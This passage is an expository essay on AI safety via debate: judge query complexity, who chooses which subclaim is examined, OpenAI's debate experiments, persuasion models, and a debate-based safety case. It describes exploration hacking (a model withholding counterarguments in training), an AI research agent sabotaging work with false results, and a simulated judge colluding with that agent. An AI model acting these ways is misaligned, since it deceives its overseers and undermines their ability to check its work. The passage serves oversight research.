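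Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game*, a specification for rollups on Ethereum, divides the search into two stages. Claims in the upper part of the tree are about the rollup's state after a given block of transactions, while those further down are about the state of a simulated computer after a given instruction. At the bottom, the blockchain executes one instruction, according to Optimism's *The Game's Afoot*. Base's *Fault Proof*, the specification of another rollup, likewise has the parties "bisect a dispute down to a single instruction".

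These systems can rely on conditions that ordinary arguments don't meet. *Dave* (2024), a design for a similar dispute procedure, requires the referee and players to agree on the starting state and the rule for each step before they begin. Each step then has one correct outcome, and the referee never misjudges it. Two people arguing about whether a research project is sound have no such rule.

The procedure protects the result only if someone honest takes part. Nehab and Teixeira stress that it lets an honest party disprove a false result but never proves a result correct. If two dishonest parties post different false results, one of them can win. The honest party also has to object in time. Optimism gives each side a chess clock, and once the clock on a claim runs out, nobody can challenge that claim, so a rollup has to wait before it treats a result as final. AI debate has the same weakness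 if Bob is poor at spotting mistakes, except that the judge may not notice that nobody competent has objected.

### Counting the bits the judge reads

In the PSPACE theorem, the judge reads the entire debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how little the judge needs to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a question as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to be sure of deciding correctly when the honest debater plays well. The count includes bits of the question as well as bits of the debate, and the judge can choose each bit based on the previous ones. Anything the debaters write that the judge doesn't read is not counted.

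Their main upper bound concerns circuits, networks of simple gates that each compute something like AND or OR from two bits. If a circuit with s gates can answer the question, the judge needs at most

log(s) + 3

bits, where the logarithm is to base 2. The proof is short. Alice writes down the output of every gate in the circuit. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs, or points to the final output if it contradicts the answer she is defending. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log(s) bits, and then three more bits: Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. The judge knows what kind of gate it is and can see at once whether the output is right.

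For a circuit with a billion gates, the number takes 30 bits, so the judge reads 33 bits in all, while Alice writes a billion.

Bob's 30 bits identify the place to check, as his choices do in the halving debate. Each choice of a first or second half is one bit, so 20 choices identify one step among 1,048,576. But in the halving debate Alice writes down only 20 midpoints, while here she writes down everything and Bob names the place all at once.

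The 2026 paper also considers a debate in which the debaters take turns choosing an input, moving down through the circuit one gate at a time. The judge has to read the whole path, which can be long in a deep circuit. For a circuit of a million gates arranged 1,000 deep, this debate takes up to 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for naming the faulty gate.

The judge must read at least a certain number of bits. Suppose the debate is about whether a string of n bits contains an even number of ones. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so the judge must look at each bit in at least one possible debate. A judge who reads ℓ bits, using the bits already read to choose the next position, can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 different positions across all possible debates. This must be at least n, so ℓ must be greater than log₂(n). For a string of a million bits, the judge must read at least 20. Letting the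 judge toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers the minimum by no more than about three bits.

The central theorem is that a judge can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly by reading O(log n) bits of a debate, or at most a fixed multiple of log n. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus advice, a text of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the question. So if a debate of polynomial length can settle a question, another debate can settle it while the judge reads very little.

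The proof applies the circuit trick to the judge. The debaters first hold the ordinary PSPACE debate, which a polynomial-time judge could decide by reading all of it. Alice then writes out every step of that judge's computation, Bob names a step that she got wrong, and a new judge checks only that step. The first judge's computation fits in a circuit of polynomial size, and the logarithm of a polynomial is at most a multiple of log n, so the new judge reads at most a multiple of log n bits. In the other direction, a judge who reads so few bits can reach only polynomially many places in the debate, so the debaters can leave out the rounds that no judge would ever look at. The debate then has polynomial length, and a table small enough to serve as advice can list everything the judge might do.

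For an input of a million bits, the judge needs at least 20 queries and can need more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that verification takes only around 20, however complex the problem, but if the judge's computation takes n³ gates, for example, the upper bound is about 63. The true number may be smaller, and proving that a question needs even log(n) + 6 bits would be a breakthrough. For a question in NP, such a proof would show that every circuit that answers it has at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound the paper cites is about 5n.

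Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* that a judge can decide any question in PSPACE by reading a fixed number of bits of a debate, however long the debate is. The debaters must write in a special redundant code, and the judge chooses at random which bits to read, with a small chance of reaching the wrong answer. This number is below the minimum of log(n) but doesn't contradict it, because it doesn't include the bits the judge reads from the question itself.

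### What a bit costs a person

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use their count to measure the cost of human oversight, since human time is usually among the most expensive resources. But 30 of the 33 bits in the billion-gate debate are just the address of a gate. The other three require almost no thought, because the judge only needs to know, say, that 1 AND 0 makes 0. In the code-review debate, the judge's finding about the library version would count as one bit whether it took a glance, an afternoon or a month-long experiment.

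The judge can also understand a gate without reading the rest of the circuit, because its address specifies what kind of gate it is and which other gates feed into it. A sentence from the middle of a long written argument may depend on definitions hundreds of pages earlier, and the judge may have to read some of those pages to understand it.

Irving and colleagues consider how a person might judge a proof without reading all of it. In their example, Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and that its first mistake is in a certain lemma. The judge has never studied the field. The debaters eventually agree that "the free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is therefore unique. The judge can see that Alice is wrong without knowing what a functor is. Alice can't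 blame an earlier statement instead, because she has already said where the first mistake is.

They expect this example to make readers uneasy, and they partly share the worry. People may be bad at checking logic that contains words they don't understand, and a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. They also imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory that is enough, but judging this way is unnatural for people, and they suspect it would lead to more errors.

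The proof also does not directly apply to a human judge. To get down to O(log n) bits, Alice writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, which nobody can do for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem for cases where the judge is a large language model or another system whose workings the debaters can't exploit. They also leave open how many bits the judge would need if the debaters had limited computing power, or if some steps called for a human value judgement.

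## Who chooses the part to examine?

In the debates so far, Alice made an argument and Bob, who knew where she had gone wrong, chose which part to examine. The rules could instead let Alice or the judge choose, select a part at random, or have the debaters compete for the choice. If Alice's whole argument is true and the judge never misjudges a leaf, she wins no matter how the part is chosen. The selection rule matters when the argument contains a false statement, and it matters most when the argument contains only one.

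### Finding one false leaf

Take the earlier tree of ten thousand leaves, with ten subclaims to a claim and four levels, and suppose that exactly one leaf is false. A fully informed Bob always leads the judge to it. A random draw has one chance in ten of staying on track in each round. With q subclaims per split and d levels, it reaches the false leaf with probability

q⁻ᵈ.

This probability is one in ten thousand for Alice's argument. For the million-step program, which takes 20 halvings, it is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. After a single wrong choice, the debate can no longer reach the error, because every claim in the chosen part of the tree is true.

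A judge who understands part of the argument chooses better than chance but worse than a fully informed opponent. If the judge picks the false subclaim with probability p in each round, the probability of reaching the false leaf over d rounds is pᵈ.

| Chance of the right choice in each round | After 4 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 1 in a million |
| 75% | 32% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 66% | 12% |
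| 99% | 96% | 82% |

A judge who partly understands the argument can do much better than chance in a shallow tree. If the judge can rule out eight of the ten subclaims in each of four rounds and guesses between the other two, the chance of choosing correctly every time rises from one in 10,000 to one in 16. Partial understanding helps much less in a deep tree. A judge who chooses correctly in the first ten of 20 halvings and then has to guess has only one chance in 1,024 of getting the rest right.

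The same table applies to Bob if he is good but not perfect at spotting errors. With a 90% chance of spotting the error in each round, he loses track of it in most 20-round debates. The original theory avoids this only by assuming that the honest debater can simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps, an assumption that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

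Guessing is more likely to find an error when there are more of them, but only in proportion to their number. Barnes and colleagues point out that each random halving discards about half the errors, so a debate with many more rounds than log₂(errors) will probably miss them all. If 1,000 of the million steps are wrong and they are spread evenly, about one wrong step is left after ten random halvings, with ten more to go, so the chance of ending on a wrong step is about one in a thousand.

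### What a dishonest debater does with the choice

Alice would never choose her own false leaf if she knew where it was, so letting debaters choose which part of their own argument to examine makes sense only if something else limits the choice. In prover-estimator debate, for example, the opponent first assigns a probability to each subclaim.

Letting the opponent choose has the reverse problem, since a dishonest Bob can steer the debate over a true argument towards a leaf that the judge will get wrong. Neither debater can influence a random draw, but if a dishonest Alice has only one false leaf, the draw will nearly always miss it.

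Alternatively, each debater could propose a subclaim, and a coin toss could decide between them. Bob proposes the false one and Alice a true one, so Bob has to win all four tosses. In a halving debate this is no better than a random draw, because Alice always proposes the other half.

| Who chooses | What the chooser must know | How a dishonest debater can exploit it | What the judge reads | Chance of reaching Alice's one false leaf |
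|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her opponent | Which subclaim is false, in every round | Attack a true argument where the judge is likely to err | One leaf and its context | Certain, if the opponent knows enough |
| Alice | Where her own argument is weak | Steer away from the weak part | One leaf and its context | None |
| The judge | Enough to tell which subclaim is doubtful | Make the false part look routine | Every subclaim on offer, 40 in all | 1 in 10,000 by guessing, more with understanding |
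| A random draw | Nothing | Hope for luck | One leaf and its context | 1 in 10,000 |
| A coin, between two proposals | Which subclaim is false (the honest debater) | Take over about half the rounds | One leaf and its context | 1 in 16 |

These chances assume that the chooser may pick any part of Alice's argument. OpenAI's researchers developed rules that limit the choice to points the debaters dispute, which changes these chances considerably.

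### From free text to a fixed format

Barnes and colleagues started in 2019 without a rule for choosing which part of an argument to examine. Debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters about whatever they liked. The honest debater was supposed to focus on the flaw in the other side's argument, but the dishonest debater could often ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or complain that it was too vague.

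In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and added a new question, to stall and take over the direction of the debate. Judges had trouble keeping track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. Debaters often just repeated slightly different versions of their most convincing point.

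The researchers first blamed the judges, who were online workers trying to finish quickly. But the debates remained unreliable with smart and motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and they didn't think free-text debates would achieve that.

Their structured format from early 2020 works like this:

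1. Both debaters present a short case at the same time, and then each objects to parts of the other's.
2. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own case. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's argument.
3. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, in which one debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection.
4. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its depth limit, the judge decides the latest round. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

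The prime-counting debate described earlier follows these steps. It begins with a dispute over whether there are nine or eight primes up to 20, moves to the numbers up to 10, and ends with those between 5 and 10. The judge reads the earlier rounds only for context.

A debater can still give an evasive answer under these rules, but doing so no longer changes the subject, because both debaters have to argue about an objection once it is the topic of the round.

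### Letting the dishonest side choose

Barnes and colleagues had not decided who should pick the objection in the third step, so to be conservative they let the dishonest debater do it. The dishonest debater can choose only from the disputed points. Letting them choose any part of their own argument would be hopeless. If the honest debater has objected only to false claims and challenged only bad objections, they are right about every disputed point.

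So the honest debater needs the same knowledge as before, but uses it when objecting. Objecting to every claim doesn't replace that knowledge. Suppose Bob doesn't know which of Alice's three claims is false, so he objects to all of them. Alice challenges all three objections and picks one about a true claim. Bob then has to defend a bad objection and deserves to lose.

Even against a well-informed opponent, the dishonest debater benefits from choosing, because they can pick the dispute that the judge is most likely to get wrong, or one too large to settle before the depth limit. Letting them choose is a useful test, because if the honest debater still wins, they should also win under more favourable rules. But it can only be used as a test, because the organisers have to know which debater is dishonest. They won't know this when debate is used to train AI systems on questions that nobody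 else can answer.

### Loops

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were suggesting that both debaters propose which part to examine next, with a coin flip deciding between them. This treats both sides equally and doesn't require knowing who is honest. But it also lets the dishonest debater stall by asking the same question again whenever they win the flip, so the debate may never reach a statement the judge can understand.

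Stalling is very effective when the honest debater must win several rounds in a row. If every toss that Alice wins takes the debate back to the start, and Bob needs five consecutive wins to reach a leaf, the debate will take 62 tosses on average. If he needs 20 consecutive wins, it will take about two million. A depth limit would end the loop, but the judge would face a question as large as the original. Bob could point out a short loop to the judge, who can see that the question has come up before. This is harder if Alice rewords the question each time or makes the loop longer than the text the judge reads.

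Barnes and Christiano's solution is to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which subclaim to examine next. At the end of each round, both say whether they are willing to do this. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one of them gets the choice at random. If neither is, the debate ends.

They don't specify how small the penalty for choosing is. Suppose the winner of the debate gets 1 point, the loser gets −1, and only the debater who actually chooses has 0.02 deducted. Suppose again that Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20 and Bob claims there are eight, and that the judge can check only a very short range of numbers.

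At the end of the first round, Alice has said that there are five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20, and Bob has said that there are four in each range. If the debate stopped here, the judge would have to guess, so each debater could expect a score of about 0. Bob can do better by choosing which part to examine twice, first the numbers up to 10 and then those between 5 and 10, where the judge can see that he is right. He is therefore willing to give up some of his score for the right to choose. If Alice isn't, he chooses both times and finishes with 0.96, while she gets −1.

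Alice could instead offer to pay in every round and use her turns to return to the original question, but this would only delay her loss. Bob would then need to win two tosses in a row, which takes six tosses on average, with each player winning three. He would finish with about 0.94 and Alice with about −1.06.

The same rule discourages Alice from defending a false claim with a circular argument. She can pay to keep repeating the circle, but she never reaches a statement that wins her the debate. Bob, who has a finite argument for his answer, can pay for a few rounds and recover what he paid by winning.

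The payment has to suit the depth of the argument, though. If Bob needs six wins in a row against an Alice who always returns to the start, each will make 63 payments on average. At 0.02 points per payment, Bob loses 1.26 points, which is more than he gains by winning instead of leaving the judge to guess. If he believes she will keep going, he may give up. A smaller payment would keep him in the debate, but Alice would also lose fewer points by stalling.

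Payments could also discourage useful objections. Vojtech Kovarik, whom Demski quotes in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Mentioning it would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but keep quiet if it means that both debaters lose. Kovarik warns that any departure from fully opposed interests is likely to create trade-offs like this. A payment that nobody receives is one such departure, because it lowers the debaters' combined score. Giving the payment to the opponent would avoid that particular problem.

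### What silence tells the judge

A debate can end before it reaches a small statement because nobody objects, a debater concedes every objection, or neither debater is willing to give up anything to continue. The judge then has to work out what the lack of further argument means.

Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that they would more likely than not have found an objection valid after a debate if a debater had conceded it. For all other claims, the judges were to assume that there was no obvious objection they would probably have accepted. The researchers were fairly sure these instructions were wrong, because debaters concede and object in whatever way helps them win.

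Their example starts with a dishonest debater who has a 10% chance of winning. Any objection with a better chance than that is worth making, since winning the next round wins the whole debate. Suppose an objection would succeed 15% of the time. If the honest debater challenges it, their chance of winning falls from 90% to 85%. If conceding would leave them with 88%, they should concede. The judge, following the instructions, then assumes that the objection was probably valid, even though it would have failed 85% of the time.

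A missing objection can mislead in the same way. An honest debater with a 90% chance of winning has no reason to object to a false claim if debating that claim would lower the chance to 80%. A better instruction to judges would have to account for this, but the debaters would then adapt to the new instruction. Barnes and colleagues left the question open.

The judge can't simply ignore a debater's refusal to say which subclaim is wrong either. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Demski (2020) imagines a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and must decide the sum of a long list. One debater says 92. The other says 91, with the first half summing to 50 and the second to 41. The first debater calls this a lie but won't say which half is wrong. A judge who believes only what they can check learns nothing from the two half-sums. Splitting the sum has only given the second debater's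 opponent more to attack, so neither debater has a reason to do it.

Demski also considers a judge who accepts every statement that nobody refutes, which rewards whoever speaks last. In an answer on the same page, Christiano proposes that the judge's trust in a statement should depend on how many rounds are left. If N more rounds are possible and nobody challenges a statement, the judge should assume its author could have defended it in a debate of N rounds. If no rounds are left, the judge should make their best guess.

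For Demski's list, this means an opponent's silence about the sum of eight numbers is evidence that the sum is right when at least two more rounds are possible. An opponent who thought the sum was wrong could have narrowed the dispute to four numbers and then to two, which the judge can add. With no rounds left, the opponent could not have shown the mistake. Under Christiano's rule, the debater who splits the sum should also beat the one who refuses, because refusing leaves the half-sums unchallenged.

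The rule assumes that the debaters are competent, which Christiano acknowledges is false early in training. Even with trained debaters, he would conclude only that neither expected to win by a significant margin in a further debate of N rounds. This is close to what a judge could infer when neither debater is willing to pay for another round. In his view, the open research question is how much a judge can learn from this about whether a statement is true. He didn't consider that question the main practical obstacle at the time, and the judges in his experiments assumed that both debaters' answers were reasonable.

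### When the debate should stop

Demski objects to telling debaters how long the debate will be, because in the last round they can make claims that nobody has time to criticise, and in the round before that, claims that would take two rounds to refute. He suggests ending the debate at random, with the same chance after every round, so that the expected amount of further criticism is the same for every statement.

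But a random ending often cuts off a dispute before it reaches a leaf. If the debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each round, only 12% of debates last through 20 halvings. Christiano instead relies on the judge to be sceptical at the end. If a debater says in the last round that X follows from Y and Z, the judge should accept this only if Y, Z and the inference are self-evident. Otherwise the judge should stay unsure, and an answer like "I don't know but I suspect X" should beat a confident one.

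In July 2020, Christiano also described a change to what happens after a debate about a subclaim. Whoever won that debate used to win everything, but under the new rules the debaters return to the original question and may make new arguments or concede. A debater who made an untenable claim eventually receives a penalty for it, in addition to whatever they lost in the subclaim debate. This makes a bad choice of subclaim less final, but the judge has to read more than one line of argument.

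### Should the judge choose?

Both the payment rule and the structured format leave the choice to the debaters, at least one of whom may want to hide something. A judge has no stake in the answer and, if given the choice, can refuse to follow a debater's change of subject, notice when a question comes back in different words, and ask about the step that seems least clear.

The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, on FAR.AI's website, presents a research agenda for "human-moderated AI-AI debate", in which the judge takes a more active part. The judge and the two debaters hold an unstructured conversation, and the debaters may offer evidence such as scientific papers or code that the judge can run. The judge should settle on an answer with high confidence only after hearing a fully satisfactory reason to believe it. The judge can remain unconvinced even if one debater has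 been clearer and more cooperative and has answered every point. The hope is that whenever people rely on an answer, a person will have fully understood why it is correct.

This removes much of what a debater gains from a misleading choice, because a debater who leads the judge to a true but irrelevant point has not given a satisfactory reason for the answer. But it also gives up some of the saving in work that makes debate attractive. To choose well in Alice's tree, the judge has to compare ten subclaims in each of four rounds, and might need to examine many branches to be fully satisfied.

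A judge who chooses can be manipulated too. Alice can make her false subclaim look routine and a true one sound surprising, so that the judge examines the true one. In the halving debate, the judge has no sensible basis for choosing, because checking Alice's midpoint means running half the program.

In OpenAI's free-text debates, capable judges who could talk to the debaters still didn't reach reliable verdicts. This is some evidence against relying on the judge's questions, but it doesn't directly test letting the judge choose which part to examine. No rule made debaters stay on the point the judge asked about, so the verdicts may have been unreliable because debaters evaded questions rather than because judges asked about the wrong things.

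As a compromise, the judge could choose from the objections that the debaters have challenged. The judge would then need to read only the objections, which the 2020 rules limit to 250 characters per debater in each round. If the honest debater has objected only to false claims, the judge can't make a disastrous choice, and the dishonest debater can no longer pick the dispute most likely to fool the judge. But the honest debater still has to know which claims are false.

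## Why might debaters know better than the judge where to look?

A judge who chooses between ten subclaims has to do so before hearing the arguments for any of them. Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's debate experiments, explained why this is difficult in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. If two physicists each say that the other's argument contains a flaw, a layperson can't tell which alleged flaw to ask about. Careful reading doesn't help, because the layperson doesn't know enough physics. Barnes said such a judge would "just be guessing every time". The physicists usually know which flaw is real, so they don't have to guess.

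### Searching someone else's tree

Barnes pictures one debater, Alice, holding an argument tree in her head while the other, Bob, searches it for a flawed leaf. To search well, Bob has to know the subject well enough to recognise a false subclaim. He also has to foresee how Alice will defend it, because one line of attack may eventually expose a lie while another only confirms things she got right.

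In the code-review debate, the reviewer disputed one step in a long trace. That step wouldn't have looked suspicious to the judge, but the reviewer may already have known that production ran the wrong version of the library and that a person could look the version up. Buhl and colleagues expect good debaters in general to anticipate how the debate will go after each argument they could make, and to pick the best path.

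Bob may know that a claim is wrong without being able to show it, like the physicist who only has a feeling that an approach will get messy. Barnes suggests people may discard their reasoning once they have the answer. She hopes AI debaters will do better, since debate rewards a model for explaining its reasoning convincingly.

### Why Bob would want to look there

Bob's knowledge helps the judge only if Bob has a reason to use it. If the judge decides every leaf correctly, Bob can win only by leading the debate to a false one. A reviewer paid by the hour could spend the time on harmless details, but Bob would lose the debate if he did that.

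Alice's opponent is rewarded for winning, though, not for finding errors, so he has an incentive to choose the part where she is most likely to lose. That will be the false part if there is one and the judge can recognise that it is false.

Bob also has to act on the incentive. Buhl and colleagues worry about *exploration hacking*, in which a model in training avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, a model might hold back good counterarguments that it doesn't want people to know about. The judge might then wrongly conclude that an unrefuted argument can't be refuted. One of their early ideas is to train Bob further while leaving Alice unchanged. If Alice's reward hardly falls, they would take that as evidence that she had not been exploration hacking. They do not yet know how to rule the problem out.

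### Do copies know the same things?

Debate proposals often use two copies of the same model, which are equally skilled, so neither should win by being the better debater. Barnes thinks this may be close to the best anyone can hope for. She sees little hope for overseeing such systems if people don't favour the truth at least slightly when the sides are evenly matched.

Even if Alice and Bob are copies with the same general knowledge and abilities, Bob won't necessarily recognise a falsehood that Alice has planned, because he hasn't done the same thinking. Alice may spend her effort constructing a subtle false argument while Bob spends his preparing the true one. Similarly, if two identical systems are given a puzzle each and whichever finishes first is rewarded, each will spend all its time on its own puzzle. Neither will know what the other has worked out, even though both can see both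 puzzles.

One reply is to let the debaters also share their internal computation. A neural network's intermediate results are large sets of numbers called activations, and two debaters running on top of one network could both use the same activations. Barnes has an arrangement like this in mind when she says Bob should know what Alice is planning to answer.

The details of such a design are uncertain, and even with access to Alice's activations, Bob would have to be trained to use them. Sharing also can't give Bob anything that Alice doesn't have, so if she has produced a false argument without knowing where it goes wrong, he may not be able to find the flaw either.

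### Choosing which reference to call

Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which a listener can make only one check and must decide how to use advice from a speaker who has a stake in the outcome. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, give the example of a job applicant who has had two similar jobs. The employer wants to hire the applicant if they did well enough on average, but has time to interview only one of the previous employers. The applicant knows how both jobs went and wants the new job regardless.

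Suppose an applicant has two past jobs, each scored from 0 to 1 with all combinations equally likely, and deserves the new job if the scores add up to at least 1. If the employer ignores what the applicant says, the best plan is to check one job and hire anyone who scored at least 1/2 in it. This gives the wrong result a quarter of the time. For example, someone who scored 0.6 in that job and 0.1 in the other gets hired without deserving it.

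The employer can do better by letting the applicant choose which job to check and requiring a score of at least 2/3 in that job. The chance of a mistake falls to one in six. The employer still accepts some undeserving applicants, such as one with scores of 0.8 and 0.1, and rejects some deserving ones, such as one who scored 0.6 in both jobs. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no other rule makes fewer mistakes in this case.

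The choice is useful because the applicant knows which score is higher. But applicants always choose the job with the higher score, so the employer has to raise the required score to allow for this. If it stayed at 1/2, the chance of a mistake would return to a quarter, and every mistake would be hiring an undeserving applicant. The more recent *Information transmission in persuasion models* (2024) uses the same idea. It describes a firm that gains by letting a worker pick one of several "evaluation tracks", including one for workers with better technical skills.

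Letting Alice choose a part of her own argument puts her in the applicant's position. A judge could allow for this by holding the part she picks to a higher standard. This works in the job example because a high score in one job makes it more likely that the total is high enough. It wouldn't work if all ten thousand leaves of an argument must be true, because one excellent leaf is almost no evidence about the others.

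Some mistakes are unavoidable with a single check and a single speaker. Suppose each of an applicant's two jobs went either well or badly, and the employer wants only people who did well in both. When such a person applies and makes their case, rejecting them is a mistake. But whichever job the employer checks, someone who did well only in that job could have made the same case and passed. Whatever rule the employer uses, the chances of a mistake for these three people (the one who did well in both jobs and the two who did well in only one) add up to at least 1.

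### When the listener should toss a coin

Sometimes the listener should let the speaker narrow down what to check, then choose at random from what remains. Suppose the applicant has had three jobs, each of which went well or badly, and deserves the new one if at least two went well. The eight possible combinations are equally likely, and the employer can still check only one job.

| Rule | Who gets the wrong result | Mistakes in 8 cases |
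|---|---|---|
| Always check the first job | Someone who did well only in the first job, and someone who did well only in the other two | 2 |
| Let the applicant choose the job to check | Anyone who did well in exactly one job | 3 |
| Let the applicant name two good jobs, then check one of them at random | Anyone who did well in exactly one job, half the time | 1.5 |

Letting the applicant choose freely is worse here than not listening at all. The last rule is better because the applicant has to claim more than the employer can check. An applicant with only one good job must also present a bad one as good, and the employer catches the lie half the time. According to Glazer and Rubinstein, the best rule without randomness makes two mistakes.

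Randomness also helps when one fact alone gives no information about the answer. Suppose a suspect's lawyer says that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one of them. Each testimony could take any of ten forms, and all hundred combinations are equally likely. The judge can ask the lawyer what each witness said and then check one testimony at random. If the testimonies actually agree, the lawyer has to misreport one, and the judge discovers this half the time. Across the hundred combinations, this rule makes five mistakes on average, while any rule without randomness makes at least nine.

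In both cases, the speaker has to commit to an account before learning which part the listener will check. Glazer and Rubinstein show that when there are two facts and the listener can check only one, at least one of the best rules requires no randomness beyond a fair coin. They also show that the listener has no reason to abandon that rule after hearing the speaker.

### What an opponent adds

These rules make mistakes partly because nobody is there to contradict the speaker. *Debates and Decisions* (2001), also by Glazer and Rubinstein, has two debaters who both know all the facts. Each of five facts favours one side or the other, which gives 32 possible combinations, and the listener wants to side with whoever has at least three. In the main analysis, the debaters can only prove facts in their own favour, and the listener has time for two proofs.

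| Rule | Fewest mistakes in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| Alice proves two facts and Bob says nothing | 4 |
| Both prove one fact at the same time | 5 |
| Alice proves one fact, and Bob answers by proving another | 3 |
| Alice lists three facts without proof, and Bob tries to prove that one of them favours him | 0 |

The last rule never fails. If at least three facts favour Alice, she lists three of them and Bob can't refute any. If fewer do, any three facts she lists will include one that favours Bob, and he proves it. The listener examines at most one fact. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this rule only in a comment, since they were mainly interested in how one proven argument can counter another. The rule is very close to a recursive debate with a single round.

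This method depends on Bob knowing the facts. Suppose only two facts favour Alice, so she adds a false one to her list, and Bob can't tell which of the three is false. If he picks one at random, he catches her a third of the time, but the listener could do the same without him.

### What a counterargument gives away

When Alice proves one fact and Bob answers with another, whether Bob's answer succeeds under the best rule depends on which fact Alice proved, even though all five facts carry equal weight. For some pairs of facts, neither is a good answer to the other.

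Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already argue this way. They asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine a debate about whether education has improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent shows that it has got worse in Bangkok, and the student has equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, but time to present only one. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, the closest city to Bangkok, although nothing in the question made nearby cities more relevant. In another group of 62, where the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% chose Brussels.

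Their explanation is that leaving out the obvious answer looks like an admission. If Bob answers Bangkok with Cairo instead of Manila, listeners may conclude that the evidence from Manila goes against him. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, they likewise observe that people who argue often mean more than they literally say.

A judge in an AI debate could draw similar conclusions from Bob's choice of subclaim. If any competent opponent would have attacked Alice's statistics first and Bob attacks her definitions instead, the statistics are probably sound. But the judge needs some understanding of the subject to know what a competent opponent would attack first.

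The debaters and the judge also need to share the convention. Glazer and Rubinstein's best rule is a table of which facts count as answers to which others, and nobody would guess it. They also considered a rule that people could state in ordinary words, under which Bob must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. This rule makes seven mistakes in 32 cases, which is more than the judge would make by hearing only Alice and requiring her to prove two facts from the same region.

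### What the judge knows

In these models the listener understands every fact perfectly once someone presents it. Real judges may not, and they know best what they find unclear. In the perpetual-motion debate, only the boss knows whether the engineer's explanation of the word "energy" made sense. This is a good reason to let the judge ask for another explanation or say that a leaf is still too hard. But a boss who doesn't realise they have misunderstood the word won't ask for help.

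The judge may also know things that the debaters don't. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding. They conclude that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things that the models didn't. This advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

Training rewards debaters according to the judge's verdicts, so they can learn which explanations people follow and which mistakes people make. An honest debater can use this knowledge to lead the dispute to a leaf that the judge will get right, and a dishonest debater can use it to lead the dispute to one that the judge will get wrong.

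A dishonest Alice can exploit the judge's errors too. If the judge gets 1% of leaves wrong and Alice's one false leaf is in a random place, an honest Bob leads the judge to it and loses only 1% of the time. But if Alice knows the judge's weaknesses, she can try to build her argument so that the false leaf is one the judge will get wrong.

Barnes accepts that debaters might find arguments that people wrongly consider convincing. She suggests letting the debaters argue about whether a claim uses a dubious persuasive strategy, having people other than the judge watch for anything suspicious, and banning certain kinds of rhetoric. She thinks many of the problems that first come to mind are fixable, but she isn't confident that the method works overall. Her suggestions seem best suited to manipulative wording, and would do less about a plainly worded claim on a subject most people are wrong about.

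### Random and systematic errors

How much Bob can exploit a judge's errors depends on whether he can predict them. Suppose each judge has a 10% chance of misreading any leaf through inattention, independently of the others. Bob can't target these errors, because he doesn't know where they will happen. A majority vote among five judges also reduces the error rate to less than 1%.

Now suppose that 90% of people share a false belief about a leaf. A majority of five judges will get it wrong about 99% of the time, so voting makes the error more likely. Bob can learn about this error in training and use it whenever it helps him. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect random errors to average out during training, and worry only about systematic ones, such as those from human biases or emotions.

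Their paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The company has trained the agent through debate and continues to do so while using it. Buhl and colleagues argue that the agent is safe if four claims hold:

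- Training has taught it to play the debate game well.
- Playing well means giving correct answers most of the time.
- Its error rate stays low while it is in use.
- The setting can tolerate the remaining errors.

The claim that good play leads to correct answers depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues support the claim by imagining a process, far too large to run, that expands every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide every path. A debate should reach the same answer by following only one path. If the simulated judge is systematically wrong about something, the debate will be too.

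The sketch therefore assumes "good human input", meaning that the simulated judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the kinds of question that reach them. The assumption could fail if people are systematically wrong about the world, or if the model that imitates them misrepresents what they would say, perhaps deliberately and in collusion with the agent.

Researchers could test human judges with trial debates in subjects like mathematics, which have known answers, but the results may not carry over to other subjects. Without known answers, researchers could check for known biases but would miss any they hadn't thought of. It is also unclear how low the judges' error rate has to be. Buhl and colleagues limit their safety case sketch to questions about AI research that don't involve value judgements, where they expect people to be less biased. Even so, they consider good human input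 one of its hardest parts. They suggest, among other things, letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge
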